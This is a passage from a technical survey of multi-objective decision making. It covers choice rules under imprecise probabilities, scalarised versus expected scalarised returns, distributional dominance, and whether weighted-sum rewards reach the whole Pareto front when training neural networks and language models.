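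### The axioms that separate the rules

The strongest argument for rejecting $h$ uses a mixture of the alternatives. In another example from Troffaes, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. One of the six options pays 2.35 for certain and is maximal. But a mixture that has a 20% chance of selecting an option paying 0 on heads and 4 on tails, and an 80% chance of selecting one paying 3 on heads and 2 on tails, has an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands. Troffaes concludes that perhaps the sure 2.35 should not count as optimal. No mixture can beat an E-admissible option in this way, because under the distribution that makes the option best, a mixture's value is an average of values no higher than the option's.

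The argument is less clear if the mixture isn't available. According to Levi, Walley considers it reasonable to assume that option sets include all mixtures, in which case the dispute would hardly matter. Levi thinks such option sets are the exception, and adds that if mixtures were always available, nobody could face a choice between just two options. Bradley agrees that mixtures may be missing, but draws the opposite conclusion about $h$. He argues that it shouldn't matter to someone choosing from a particular list that a longer list would contain something better.

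De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, shows that this disagreement accounts for the whole difference between the rules. He considers rules that select some options from every finite list, and starts with a set of basic conditions that both E-admissibility and maximality satisfy. For example, adding the same gamble to every option must not change which ones the rule selects. He then studies two further axioms:

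- *Mixing.* If a rule rejects an option when mixtures of the other options are available, it also rejects the option when they are not.
- *Binariness.* A rule selects an option from a list exactly when it selects that option in a choice between it and each alternative alone.

De Bock proves that a rule satisfies the basic conditions and mixing if and only if it applies E-admissibility with some set of probabilities. If binariness replaces mixing, the same holds for maximality. A rule that satisfies both axioms must maximise expected utility with a single probability distribution. The set of probabilities doesn't have to be closed, so these results also cover someone who is sure only that a coin is biased and excludes a probability of exactly 1/2.

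The three-action example shows why the axioms conflict. When weights from 0.25 to 0.75 are admissible, an even mixture of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ beats $\pi_3$ under every weighting. The mixing axiom therefore requires a rule to reject $\pi_3$, even if nobody can use the mixture. But binariness requires the rule to keep $\pi_3$, because it is acceptable against $\pi_1$ alone and against $\pi_2$ alone. Narrowing the weights to between 0.4 and 0.6 removes the conflict over $\pi_3$, because $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ each beat it under every admissible weighting. But the axioms conflict over some other list of options as long as more than one weighting is admissible.

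De Bock's theorems make it easier to judge which axiom suits a particular application, though they don't determine which is right. The mixing axiom is plausible if randomisation is possible in principle and just happens to be missing from the list of policies. It is much less plausible if a hospital has good reasons to forbid lotteries, because the policy that beats the compromise is then one the hospital has already ruled out.

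### Measuring how far a compromise falls short

Jansen and colleagues propose a criterion between E-admissibility and maximality. It allows a different distribution against each alternative, as maximality does, but all of these distributions must lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one another. At $\varepsilon = 0$, they must be identical, which gives E-admissibility. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough, the restriction has no effect, which gives maximality.

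They illustrate the idea with a politician who consults a panel of experts. Under E-admissibility, the politician may choose only an option that at least one expert considers best. Under maximality, the politician may choose an option if, for each alternative, some expert considers the option at least as good. This can be a different expert for each alternative, however much these experts disagree with one another. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much the experts whose opinions the politician combines may disagree.

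In an example from Jansen and colleagues, the first state has a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, and the options are (1,0), (0,1), an even compromise (0.4,0.4) and an uneven one of about (0.6,0.31). The two compromises have the same minimum expected utility, and neither is E-admissible. Distance is measured by summing the differences in probability over all states. The uneven compromise passes at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, while the even one fails at 0.3 and passes at 0.6. Jansen and colleagues suggest this is a reason to prefer the uneven one.

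For policies, the criterion could distinguish near misses from poor compromises. With all weightings admissible, $\pi_3$ needs a weight of at most 1/3 against $\pi_1$ and at least 2/3 against $\pi_2$. The weight on each objective has to change by 1/3, a total of 2/3, so $\pi_3$ passes only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 2/3. If $\pi_3$ were worth (1.4,1.4) instead, the required weights would be about 0.47 and 0.53, and it would pass at $\varepsilon \approx 0.13$. Testing each option takes only one linear program, but there is no obvious principle for choosing $\varepsilon$, which is the criterion's weakness.

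Jansen and colleagues also measure how securely an option is E-admissible by the size of the set of distributions that make it best. In the same example, (1,0) is more securely E-admissible than (0,1), because it is best when the probability is between 0.5 and 0.8, while (0,1) is best between 0.3 and 0.5. An algorithm could use the same measure to shorten a long convex coverage set by dropping policies that are best only for a very narrow range of weights.

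### Which valuations are permissible

Levi's principle requires a choice to be best under some permissible valuation, and so far every permissible valuation has been a weighted sum. But an unsupported policy can be best under a non-linear utility, as $\pi_3$ is under the Tchebycheff function. If such a utility is permissible, $\pi_3$ satisfies Levi's principle. If all increasing utilities are permissible, every Pareto-optimal policy satisfies it, because each one is best under some Tchebycheff function. The principle therefore limits the choice to the convex coverage set only if permissible valuations are restricted to weighted sums.

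Levi argues for this restriction by placing two conditions on a permissible valuation. It must preserve every comparison on which the conflicting points of view agree, including those involving lotteries over the options, and it must value a lottery at the average of its possible results. In the case of George and Tony, only weighted averages of their valuations meet these conditions. If only the two men's own valuations were permissible, phased withdrawal would be forbidden even at $x = y = 0.9$, so Levi regards his requirement as a way of keeping an open mind.

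The same conditions exclude any valuation that favours $\pi_3$. An even lottery between $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ has an expected return of 1.5 on each objective, compared with 1 for $\pi_3$, so both objectives rank the lottery higher. But a valuation that makes $\pi_3$ the best of the three policies, and values a lottery at the average of its results, must rank $\pi_3$ at least as high as the lottery, which contradicts the ranking shared by both objectives. The Tchebycheff function avoids this contradiction when applied to expected returns because it also favours the lottery, but it doesn't value the lottery at the average of its results. A defender of $\pi_3$ must reject one of Levi's two conditions, and the more natural one to reject is the requirement that a valuation respect agreement between the objectives about lotteries that nobody can or will run.

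## Whether a lottery between policies can replace a compromise policy

The case against $\pi_3$ so far is that a lottery with an even chance of $\pi_1$ or $\pi_2$ has higher expected returns on both objectives. The mixture theorem extends this comparison to every unsupported policy. But someone who runs a policy once gets a single outcome, which may be much worse than the expected return.

### Averages and single outcomes

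Let $\mathbf{Z}^{\pi}$ be the discounted total of the reward vectors in one run of policy $\pi$. It varies from run to run, and its average is the value vector $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$. Scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR) apply the utility function $u$ at different points:

$$\text{SER: } u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{Z}^{\pi}]\big), \qquad \text{ESR: } \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{Z}^{\pi})\big]$$

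Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, illustrate the difference with commuting. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time, while the train costs 5 and takes 30. Someone who takes each for half of their trips averages 12.5 in cost and 20 in time. SER fits a commuter who has a monthly travel budget and only needs to be on time most days, because these averages are what matter. ESR fits a commuter who can't be late on any day, because each trip has to be judged separately. In Hayes and colleagues' version, the choice depends on the employer. With flexible hours, early days make up for late ones, but a strict employer may fine the commuter for each late arrival.

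ESR clearly suits a patient who will go through a treatment only once. Roijers and colleagues recommend SER if the policy will run many times and the returns accumulate, such as when the same person uses it each time. They recommend ESR if the policy will run only a few times, or if each run is for a different person. By this rule, a hospital that treats thousands of patients should still use ESR, because one patient's good result doesn't compensate another for a bad one.

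*Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) treats SER and ESR as special cases of a more general approach, in which one can summarise uncertain outcomes with risk measures other than the average and apply them before or after combining the objectives.

### The running example as a one-off choice

Suppose the agent chooses between $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ only once, and the user's utility is the smaller of the two returns.

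| Option | Possible outcomes | Expected returns | SER | ESR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\pi_1$ | (3,0) | (3,0) | 0 | 0 |
| $\pi_2$ | (0,3) | (0,3) | 0 | 0 |
| $\pi_3$ | (1,1) | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| Even lottery between $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ | (3,0) or (0,3) | (1.5,1.5) | 1.5 | 0 |

The lottery is the best option under SER, but under ESR it is no better than $\pi_1$ or $\pi_2$. Changing the odds doesn't help, because every draw leaves the user with nothing on one objective. More generally, if a lottery picks policy $\pi_i$ with probability $p_i$, then

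$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{Z}^{\text{mix}})\big] = \sum_i p_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{Z}^{\pi_i})\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average, so it can't exceed its largest term. Under ESR, a lottery is therefore never better than the best policy in it. A user who cares about single runs is no worse off if a hospital or regulator forbids lotteries, but may need $\pi_3$ even if they are allowed.

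*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar two-step example. The utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two returns, which ranks outcomes by the product of the returns. Under SER, an even mixture of the two extreme actions scores $\log 25$, the compromise action scores $\log 16$, and either extreme action scores $\log 9$. Under ESR, the mixture scores only $\log 9$, so the compromise is best, although it doesn't maximize any weighted sum of the returns.

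ESR satisfies one of Levi's two conditions because it values a lottery at the average value of its possible results. It can violate the other, which requires respecting agreement among the objectives about expected returns, because it can reject a lottery with higher expected returns on every objective. Someone who prefers $\pi_3$ because they care about single outcomes therefore rejects this second condition.

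### Drawing once or at every step

In the original problem, the agent acts repeatedly. It can toss a coin to choose between $a_1$ and $a_2$ once at the start, which is a mixture policy, or at every step, which is a stationary randomised policy. Both policies have the scaled value (1.5,1.5), but their individual runs are very different because the mixture policy repeats the same action throughout a run.

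Let $X$ be the scaled return on the first objective in one run. With a single toss at the start, $X$ is either 3 or 0. Both values are 1.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 1.5.

With a fresh toss at every step, the reward $x_t$ at step $t$ is 3 or 0 with equal probability. Its variance is $1.5^2 = 2.25$, and the scaled return is

$$X = (1-\gamma)\,(x_0 + \gamma x_1 + \gamma^2 x_2 + \cdots)$$

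The tosses are independent, so the variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = 2.25\,(1-\gamma)^2\,(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \cdots) = \frac{2.25\,(1-\gamma)^2}{1-\gamma^2} = 2.25\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, this is $2.25 \times 0.1/1.9 \approx 0.118$, so the standard deviation is about 0.34.

The two rewards add up to 3 at every step, so the scaled return on the second objective is $3 - X$, and the smaller of the two returns is $1.5 - |X - 1.5|$. The average distance from the mean can't exceed the standard deviation, so the smaller return is at least $1.5 - 0.34 = 1.16$ on average. A closer calculation gives about 1.22.

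| Policy, at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Expected returns | Standard deviation | SER | ESR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always $a_3$ | (1,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One toss at the start | (1.5,1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| A toss at every step | (1.5,1.5) | 0.34 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| Alternate, starting with $a_1$ | (1.58,1.42) | 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 |

Tossing a coin at every step therefore beats $\pi_3$ even for a user who cares about single runs. Under ESR, alternating does even better and uses no randomness.

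The benefit of repeated tosses depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the first step carries half the total weight, and $X$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 3. The smaller of the two returns then averages 0.75, which is worse than the 1 from $\pi_3$. But the user can still do better than $\pi_3$ by taking $a_1$ once and $a_2$ from then on, which yields exactly (1.5,1.5).

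Repeated tosses can also reduce the risk only if later actions can make up for earlier ones. In Deep Sea Treasure, a policy that randomises between the nearest and furthest treasures makes its choice on the first move, just as a mixture policy does. Replacing a mixture with a stationary randomised policy that has the same occupancy measure keeps the average returns the same but may not reduce the risk.

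### Objections to lotteries, and replies

Roijers and colleagues give a medical example where a mixture policy would be inappropriate. One patient gets strong relief from symptoms but severe side effects, while the next gets few side effects but little relief. The averages may look excellent, but each patient would probably consider their own treatment poor. Hayes and colleagues add that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. They also reject any dam policy with some chance of opening the gates and draining the reservoir, however good its other outcomes, because draining the reservoir would be catastrophic for the nearby town.

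The dam example is an objection to a terrible outcome rather than to randomising as such. ESR already accounts for that outcome if its utility is low enough. Banning randomised policies would not be enough to prevent it, because a deterministic policy can also cause a flood in bad weather.

A random choice of medicine raises a different objection, which can remain even when both medicines are equally good. A patient may want to know why they got this one, and the doctor can only describe the odds. A hospital could publish the odds and record each draw so that others can check that nobody interfered. This addresses suspicions of favouritism, but it doesn't give the patient a reason specific to their case.

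Lotteries can also lead to unequal outcomes. If the two objectives are benefits to two people, the even lottery gives one of them 3 and the other nothing. The procedure is arguably fair, because both have the same chance. Each person also expects 1.5 from the lottery and gets only 1 from $\pi_3$, so both may prefer the lottery beforehand. People often accept lotteries when a benefit or burden can't be divided. Some countries have drafted soldiers by lot, and many oversubscribed schools allocate places that way. But $\pi_3$ does divide the benefit, even if it wastes some of it. Fairness is therefore a better reason to prefer the lottery over $\pi_1$ than over $\pi_3$.

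Another reply is that good and bad draws even out over many runs. Suppose the same user faces the one-off choice repeatedly, tosses a coin each time, and cares about the smaller of the two average returns. The expected utility of the lottery is then:

| Number of runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected smaller average | 0 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.38 |

The lottery overtakes $\pi_3$, which always scores 1, at six runs. But this user doesn't need a coin, since alternating $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ averages exactly (1.5,1.5) after every second run. More runs don't help when each run is for a different person, because each patient still gets (3,0) or (0,3), though the average over a thousand patients may be close to (1.5,1.5).

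### How the Pareto set can omit the best policy

Under ESR, even the Pareto set may be too small, because it also compares policies by their expected returns. This problem can arise without lotteries, since the environment may itself be random. Roijers and colleagues describe a version of the running example in which one action leads, with equal probability, to a state that gives a reward of (3,0) at every step or to one that gives (0,3). The other action leads to a state that gives (1,1). Both policies are deterministic, and the first has higher expected returns on both objectives, so the Pareto set excludes the second. But if the utility is the product of the two returns, the first policy has utility 0 in every run, while the second has positive utility.

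*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to a patient who wants to balance effectiveness and comfort. Treatment plan A yields (1,0) or (0,1) with equal probability, while plan B always yields (0.45,0.45). Plan A has expected returns of (0.5,0.5), so it Pareto-dominates B. If the patient's utility is the product of the two returns, however, A has an expected utility of 0 and B has 0.2025. A doctor who presented only the Pareto set would leave out the plan that this patient prefers.

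### Comparing whole distributions

To avoid this problem, Röpke and colleagues compare the whole distribution of returns instead of just the average. For each vector $\mathbf{v}$, let $F^{\pi}(\mathbf{v})$ be the probability that a run of $\pi$ yields at most $v_i$ on every objective $i$. A policy $\pi$ first-order stochastically dominates $\pi'$ if

$$F^{\pi}(\mathbf{v}) \le F^{\pi'}(\mathbf{v}) \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{v}$$

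With one objective, this means $\pi$ is at least as likely as $\pi'$ to exceed any given level. Distributional dominance also requires $\pi$ to have a strictly better distribution on at least one objective considered alone. The distributional undominated set (DUS) contains every policy that no other policy distributionally dominates.

Plan B belongs to this set. The probability that effectiveness is at most 0.2, with any level of comfort, is 0.5 under plan A and 0 under plan B, so A doesn't dominate B.

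The convex distributional undominated set (CDUS) leaves out any policy that a mixture of policies distributionally dominates. In the one-off example, it keeps $\pi_3$ because every lottery between (3,0) and (0,3) has some chance of yielding 0 on an objective, and $\pi_3$ has none. This is the main difference from a convex coverage set, which can discard $\pi_3$ because a lottery has better averages.

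Röpke and colleagues prove that distributional dominance implies Pareto dominance of the expected returns. The DUS therefore contains the whole Pareto set $PS$. If $CH$ is the convex hull without any Pareto-dominated policies, the sets are related as follows:

$$CH \subseteq PS \subseteq DUS, \qquad CH \subseteq CDUS \subseteq DUS$$

Neither the Pareto set nor the CDUS always contains the other. Suppose one policy yields (1,3) or (3,1) with equal probability, and two other policies always yield (1,5) and (5,1) respectively. The first policy has expected returns of (2,2), so it is in the Pareto set. But an even lottery between the other two has a better distribution, so the CDUS omits the first policy. Conversely, a policy that always yields (2,5) Pareto-dominates one that yields (1,5) or (3,3) with equal probability, which has expected returns of (2,4). The CDUS keeps both because only the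 dominated policy can yield 3 on the first objective.

Earlier, *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) proposed the ESR set, which also relies on stochastic dominance. According to Röpke and colleagues, the ESR set's guarantee implicitly assumes that the returns on different objectives are independent. *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (2022) extends the ESR set to coordination graphs.

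### Users outside the guarantee

The DUS does not contain an optimal policy for every ESR user with an increasing utility. For two objectives, Röpke and colleagues prove that it contains all the optimal policies for users who are "multivariate risk-averse", which means that $u_{12} \le 0$, where $u_{12}$ is the mixed second derivative of the utility $u$ with respect to the two returns. For these users, a gain on one objective is worth no more when the other objective is high than when it is low. The opposite is often true for someone who wants balance. If the utility is the product of the returns, $u_{12} = 1$, so a more effective treatment is worth more to a patient who is also comfortable. The result therefore does not cover the patient in the treatment example, or a user whose utility is the smaller of the two returns.

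A small change to an example in the paper's appendix shows that this matters. Policy $X$ yields (2.1,4) with probability 2/3 and (4,2) with probability 1/3. Policy $Y$ yields (2,2), (2,4) or (4,4), each with probability 1/3. $X$ distributionally dominates $Y$, so if these are the only policies, the DUS contains only $X$. But the smaller of the two returns averages 2.07 under $X$ and 2.67 under $Y$, since only $Y$ can yield 4 on both objectives. Mertens and colleagues' claim that the DUS in theory contains all optimal policies under both SER and ESR is therefore too strong.

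Protecting every ESR user with an increasing utility requires a stricter test. $X$ may eliminate $Y$ only if its outcomes can be paired with those of $Y$, with equal probabilities, so that $X$ does at least as well on both objectives in every pair. In the example, $X$ has no outcome to pair with (4,4), so $Y$ stays. But a stricter test eliminates fewer policies, and the DUS is already large.

### How large the sets become

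To compute the DUS, Röpke and colleagues adapted Pareto Q-learning to store sets of return distributions instead of sets of vectors. The number of combinations again grows very quickly, so they rounded the distributions to three decimals and merged similar ones when a set exceeded a fixed limit. They tested the algorithm on random problems with two objectives, with five random seeds for each problem size. The last three columns of the table give the average share of the DUS that belongs to each smaller set.

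| Problem | Average time | Policies in the DUS | CDUS | Pareto set | Convex hull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 states, 2 actions, 3 steps | 1 min 21 s | 13 | 96% | 40% | 36% |
| 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps | 1 h 49 min | 372 | 61% | 6% | 3% |
| 15 states, 4 actions, 7 steps | 17 h 1 min | 639 | 53% | 3% | 1% |

The CDUS contained the whole Pareto set in all of these experiments. But in the larger problems a user would still have to consider hundreds of policies, and computing the sets took 17 hours on average for problems with only 15 states. Random problems have little structure, so realistic ones may have smaller sets.

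The extra policies in the DUS can raise a user's expected utility. In one sample problem, for a user whose utility is the product of the returns, the best Pareto-optimal policy had an expected utility of 34.87 and the best policy in the DUS had 49.59. For a user whose utility is the smaller return, the figures were 5.37 and 6.49. The same Pareto-dominated policy was best for both users. The theorem covers neither utility function, so it did not guarantee that the DUS would contain a better policy for these users.

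### Users who care about averages and single runs

Some users care about more than one timescale. Mertens and colleagues simulate an employer who assigns three workers to tasks with toxic exposure. A high dose can cause harm within a day, while smaller doses can add up over a month or over years. The policy trained for ESR rotated the workers and kept their monthly doses near the threshold. The policy trained for SER protected the two more experienced workers and sacrificed the third. Harm in this example rises steeply around the threshold and then levels off, so further exposure adds little measured harm to a worker already far above it. SER therefore doesn't always favour balance. A policy trained on daily, monthly and long-term harm together sacrificed the third worker even more often. The simulation used only three random seeds and is meant as an illustration.

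Kim and colleagues combine the two criteria in one formula. They apply several functions $f_1, \dots, f_n$ to each run's outcome, average the results over runs, and then apply another function $G$ to the averages:

$$G\big(\mathbb{E}[f_1(\mathbf{Z}^{\pi})],\ \dots,\ \mathbb{E}[f_n(\mathbf{Z}^{\pi})]\big)$$

Their algorithm includes the rewards collected so far in the state and rewards each action for how much it changes each $f_i$. These rewards add up to the final $f_i$, so the Bellman equation applies again. The algorithm learns a single policy for known functions, but its construction suggests a way to use convex coverage sets under ESR. If the user's utility is a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights, one can treat the functions as the objectives.

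In the one-off example, suppose we add the smaller of the two returns as a third objective. Then $\pi_1$, $\pi_2$ and $\pi_3$ have the values (3,0,0), (0,3,0) and (1,1,1). $\pi_3$ is best when enough of the weight is on the third objective, so a convex coverage set has to include it. But adding an objective this way works only if someone knows beforehand which functions of the outcome the user might care about.

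## Whether weighted sums suffice for neural networks and language models

Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning on several rewards at once, such as accuracy, brevity and clarity, and combine them with fixed weights. Fixed weights can miss parts of the Pareto front when policies are deterministic, but a language model picks each token (a word or part of one) at random. By the earlier argument from occupancy measures, unrestricted randomised policies leave no unsupported points. Many papers still object that fixed weights can't reach the whole front. For example, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write that fixed weighting "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts", and cite the surveys by Roijers and Hayes.

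Lu, Wang and colleagues also argue that random outputs make the mapping from a network's parameters to its objectives non-convex. That can make training harder, but it doesn't by itself make the Pareto front bend inward. Suppose a model has two possible responses, with rewards (1,0) and (0,1), and gives the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Each expected reward is an S-shaped function of the parameter $\theta$, neither convex nor concave, but the attainable pairs of expected rewards form a straight line segment.

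### Why a trained model may still fall short

A network trained on weighted sums can miss parts of the front for three reasons. The network may be too small to represent mixtures of the policies it can represent separately. Training may stop before it reaches the best policy for the given weights. The weights may also be hard to tune, so that nobody tries the ones that favour the desired policy. Only the first problem leaves Pareto-optimal policies that no weighting selects.

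These explanations make different predictions. With positive weights, no policy in the same class can dominate the exact optimum of a weighted sum. So if another method finds a model in that class that beats the weighted-sum model on every objective, training on the weighted sum must have failed to reach that optimum. If the new model is better on some objectives and worse on others, the difference may simply come from different weights.

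A large enough language model can represent mixtures without extra memory, because its input includes the text it has already generated. To imitate an even mixture of models A and B, it averages their predictions for the next token, weighting each by the probability that its model would have produced the text so far. If that probability is 0.03 for A and 0.01 for B, A's prediction gets three quarters of the weight. Whether a particular network can learn to do this is an empirical question.

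### Training with a penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model, such as the model before this stage of training. The penalty is a multiple $\beta$ of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the responses have moved:

$$KL(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

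The formulas here are for one prompt, and averaging over prompts does not change the argument. The penalised value on objective $i$ is

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] - \beta\,KL(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

If the weights sum to one, the weighted sum of these values contains the penalty exactly once:

$$\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_i w_i r_i\Big] - \beta\,KL(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

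Training on a weighted reward with one KL penalty therefore maximises a weighted sum of the penalised values. (If the weights summed to 2, the effect would be the same as halving $\beta$.)

The expected reward is linear in the response probabilities and the KL divergence is convex, so each $J_i$ is concave. For a mixture that follows $\pi_a$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_b$ otherwise,

$$J_i(\pi_{mix}) \ge \lambda J_i(\pi_a) + (1-\lambda) J_i(\pi_b) \quad \text{for every } i$$

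A policy is unsupported only if some average of attainable vectors is higher on every objective. This inequality implies that the corresponding mixture is at least as good as that average, so the mixture dominates the policy. An unrestricted policy class therefore has no unsupported Pareto-optimal policies.

The best policy for given weights has a closed form:

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z_{\mathbf{w}}}\,\pi_{ref}(y)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(y)\Big)$$

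where $Z_{\mathbf{w}}$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimum is unique because the KL divergence is strictly convex, and it moves continuously with the weights. A user can therefore reach every point on the penalised front by choosing weights, without the ties that occur along the flat edges of an ordinary MDP's front.

With two objectives and weight $w$ on the first, differentiating the formula gives

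$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_1 - r_2\big] = \frac{1}{\beta}\operatorname{Var}(r_1 - r_2)$$

Raising $w$ therefore always shifts the balance towards the first reward, and does so faster when the penalty is weak. The first expected reward can still fall. For example, if $r_2 = 2r_1$, raising $w$ scales down the combined reward, so the policy moves back towards the reference.

As an example, take three responses with the familiar rewards (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1), and a reference model that gives them with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Its expected rewards are (1.1,1.1). The best policies have these expected rewards, before subtracting the penalty:

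| Weight $w$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | (1.15, 1.15) | (1.38, 1.38) |
| 0.55 | (1.21, 1.08) | (2.16, 0.64) |
| 0.75 | (1.51, 0.84) | (2.97, 0.02) |
| 1.00 | (1.91, 0.58) | (3.00, 0.00) |

At $\beta = 1$, giving each of the two extreme responses half the time has a penalised value of −0.11 on each objective, because the reference model rarely gives them. Always giving the compromise response has a value of 0.78. The best policy for equal weights gives the compromise 71% of the time and has a value of 1.12. At $\beta = 0.2$, most of the useful weights lie close to 0.5, so a coarse grid would find little except the extremes, leaving an apparent gap in the front that better tuning of the weights would fill.

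The closed form also implies that the optimum for any weighting is a weighted geometric average of the optimal models for the separate objectives:

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the best policy when all the weight is on objective $i$. In principle, one could train one model per objective and compute the best policies for all other weightings from these models. This holds for probabilities of whole responses, but combining the models one token at a time is only an approximation, because it normalises the probabilities at each token instead of once for the whole response.

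All of this concerns average rewards, so a user who needs each answer to be balanced would still have to include balance as one of the rewards.

### One model for every weighting

In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) similarly prove that one language model, trained to take the user's weights as input, recovers the entire Pareto front with either weighted sums or the Tchebycheff function. The proof assumes that the network can reach the maximum of the combined objective for every weighting and can represent every probability distribution over responses. Zhong and colleagues call these assumptions easy to satisfy, but a network that is too small would violate them. The theorem also describes the model only after training has found the optimum.

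One step of their proof is wrong as stated. It says that a mixture's penalised value equals the average of its members' values, which is true of the rewards but not of the KL penalty. For example, if two responses have rewards (1,0) and (0,1) and the reference model gives each half the time, the two deterministic policies average $0.5 - \beta\log 2$ on both objectives. No policy has exactly this value vector, because only the even policy has equal values on the two objectives, and those values are 0.5. The conclusion still holds because a mixture's penalised value is at least the average of its members' values, and this inequality is enough for the proof.

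Zhong and colleagues apply the same lemma to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The DPO objective is concave in the logits (the unnormalised log-probabilities) but not in the response probabilities, so the proof averages logits instead of probabilities. It reaches the same conclusion for policies that give every response a positive probability.

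*Panacea* adds a small trainable update to each of the network's weight matrices and inserts the user's objective weights into it as scaling factors. Zhong and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on helpfulness and harmlessness, drawing random objective weights for each batch. Panacea reached a hypervolume of 915, compared with 517 for Rewarded Soups, which trains one model per objective and averages their parameters. It also found a better front than 11 models trained separately at weights 0.1 apart. No model can beat the optimum for a given weighting, so some of those 11 models had probably not reached the optimum for theirs.

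With DPO, weighted sums reached a hypervolume of 0.322 on one model and 0.337 on another, compared with 0.317 and 0.334 for the Tchebycheff function. If the front had large dents, the Tchebycheff function might have scored higher, though hypervolume is a poor way to detect unsupported policies.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the weights in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and study which weights to use in training. Sampling mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it made the front collapse, and sampling weights near the extremes restored it. The objective was a weighted sum under both sampling schemes, so the collapse came from training rather than from the weighted sum. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore shifts training towards the weights on which the current model performs worst. It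 found the best front on most of their tasks in 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the GPU time needed to train a separate model for each weighting.

### A network that is too small

The clearest evidence of a true gap comes from much smaller networks. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, study linear networks that predict several quantities from the same inputs through one shared hidden layer. If that layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can fit every task as well as possible, and the front is a single point. With fewer units, fitting one task better can mean fitting another worse.

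Hu and colleagues analyse networks with either one hidden unit or one fewer hidden unit than tasks. They show that the attainable values form several curved surfaces, and that a Pareto-optimal point can lie in a valley where surfaces meet. With one hidden unit, weighted sums reach the whole front if one can flip the signs of some tasks' best predictions so that no two are negatively correlated. Under two technical assumptions, this condition is also necessary. For randomly drawn tasks, the probability that the condition holds falls very quickly as the number of tasks grows.

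For example, suppose there are three tasks of equal size, and the best predictions for any two of them have a correlation of −0.4. Flipping the signs of some predictions always leaves at least one pair negatively correlated. One Pareto-optimal network achieves (30%, 30%, 53%) of the possible fit on the three tasks. Two others achieve (70%, 0%, 70%) and (0%, 70%, 70%). Choosing between these two with equal probability gives an average of (35%, 35%, 70%), which is better than the first network on every task, so no weighting of the tasks selects the first network. But no single network with one hidden unit can match this average.

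Hu and colleagues tested this on robot-arm data with three tasks and one hidden unit. They fitted 100,000 networks using random weightings of the tasks, and the solutions clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the Pareto front. Two algorithms that look for updates improving all tasks at once found balanced solutions in the middle. Poor tuning or optimisation is unlikely to explain the gap, because they tried so many weightings and the optimum for each has a known formula.

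Hu and colleagues remove the gaps in the front by choosing randomly between two networks, which makes the front convex. Zhong and colleagues adapt their lemma from this argument, but assume that a single language model can already do the mixing. That is plausible for a model with billions of parameters, but less certain for a small update to it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only linear networks with shared inputs, so it doesn't show that large language models have such gaps.

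### Changing the weights during training

Lu, Wang and colleagues present dynamic weighting as a way to reach parts of the front that fixed weights miss. They trained Qwen3-8B on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, to be accurate, concise and clear. They used the reinforcement learning algorithms GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO. Their baselines were a gradient-based method called PAMA and three fixed weightings, which put 50%, 33% or 25% of the weight on accuracy and split the rest evenly between the other two goals.

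One of their two methods rewards the model for expanding the front. It multiplies the whole weighted reward by a factor that rises when a new version of the model increases the hypervolume. These are the average results over each front for the weighting that favours accuracy:

| Algorithm | Fixed weights: accuracy, tokens, clarity | With the extra factor: accuracy, tokens, clarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
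| GRPO | 0.832, 701, 0.962 | 0.850, 619, 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | 0.789, 837, 0.977 | 0.805, 827, 0.988 |
| RLOO | 0.827, 677, 0.965 | 0.829, 813, 0.940 |

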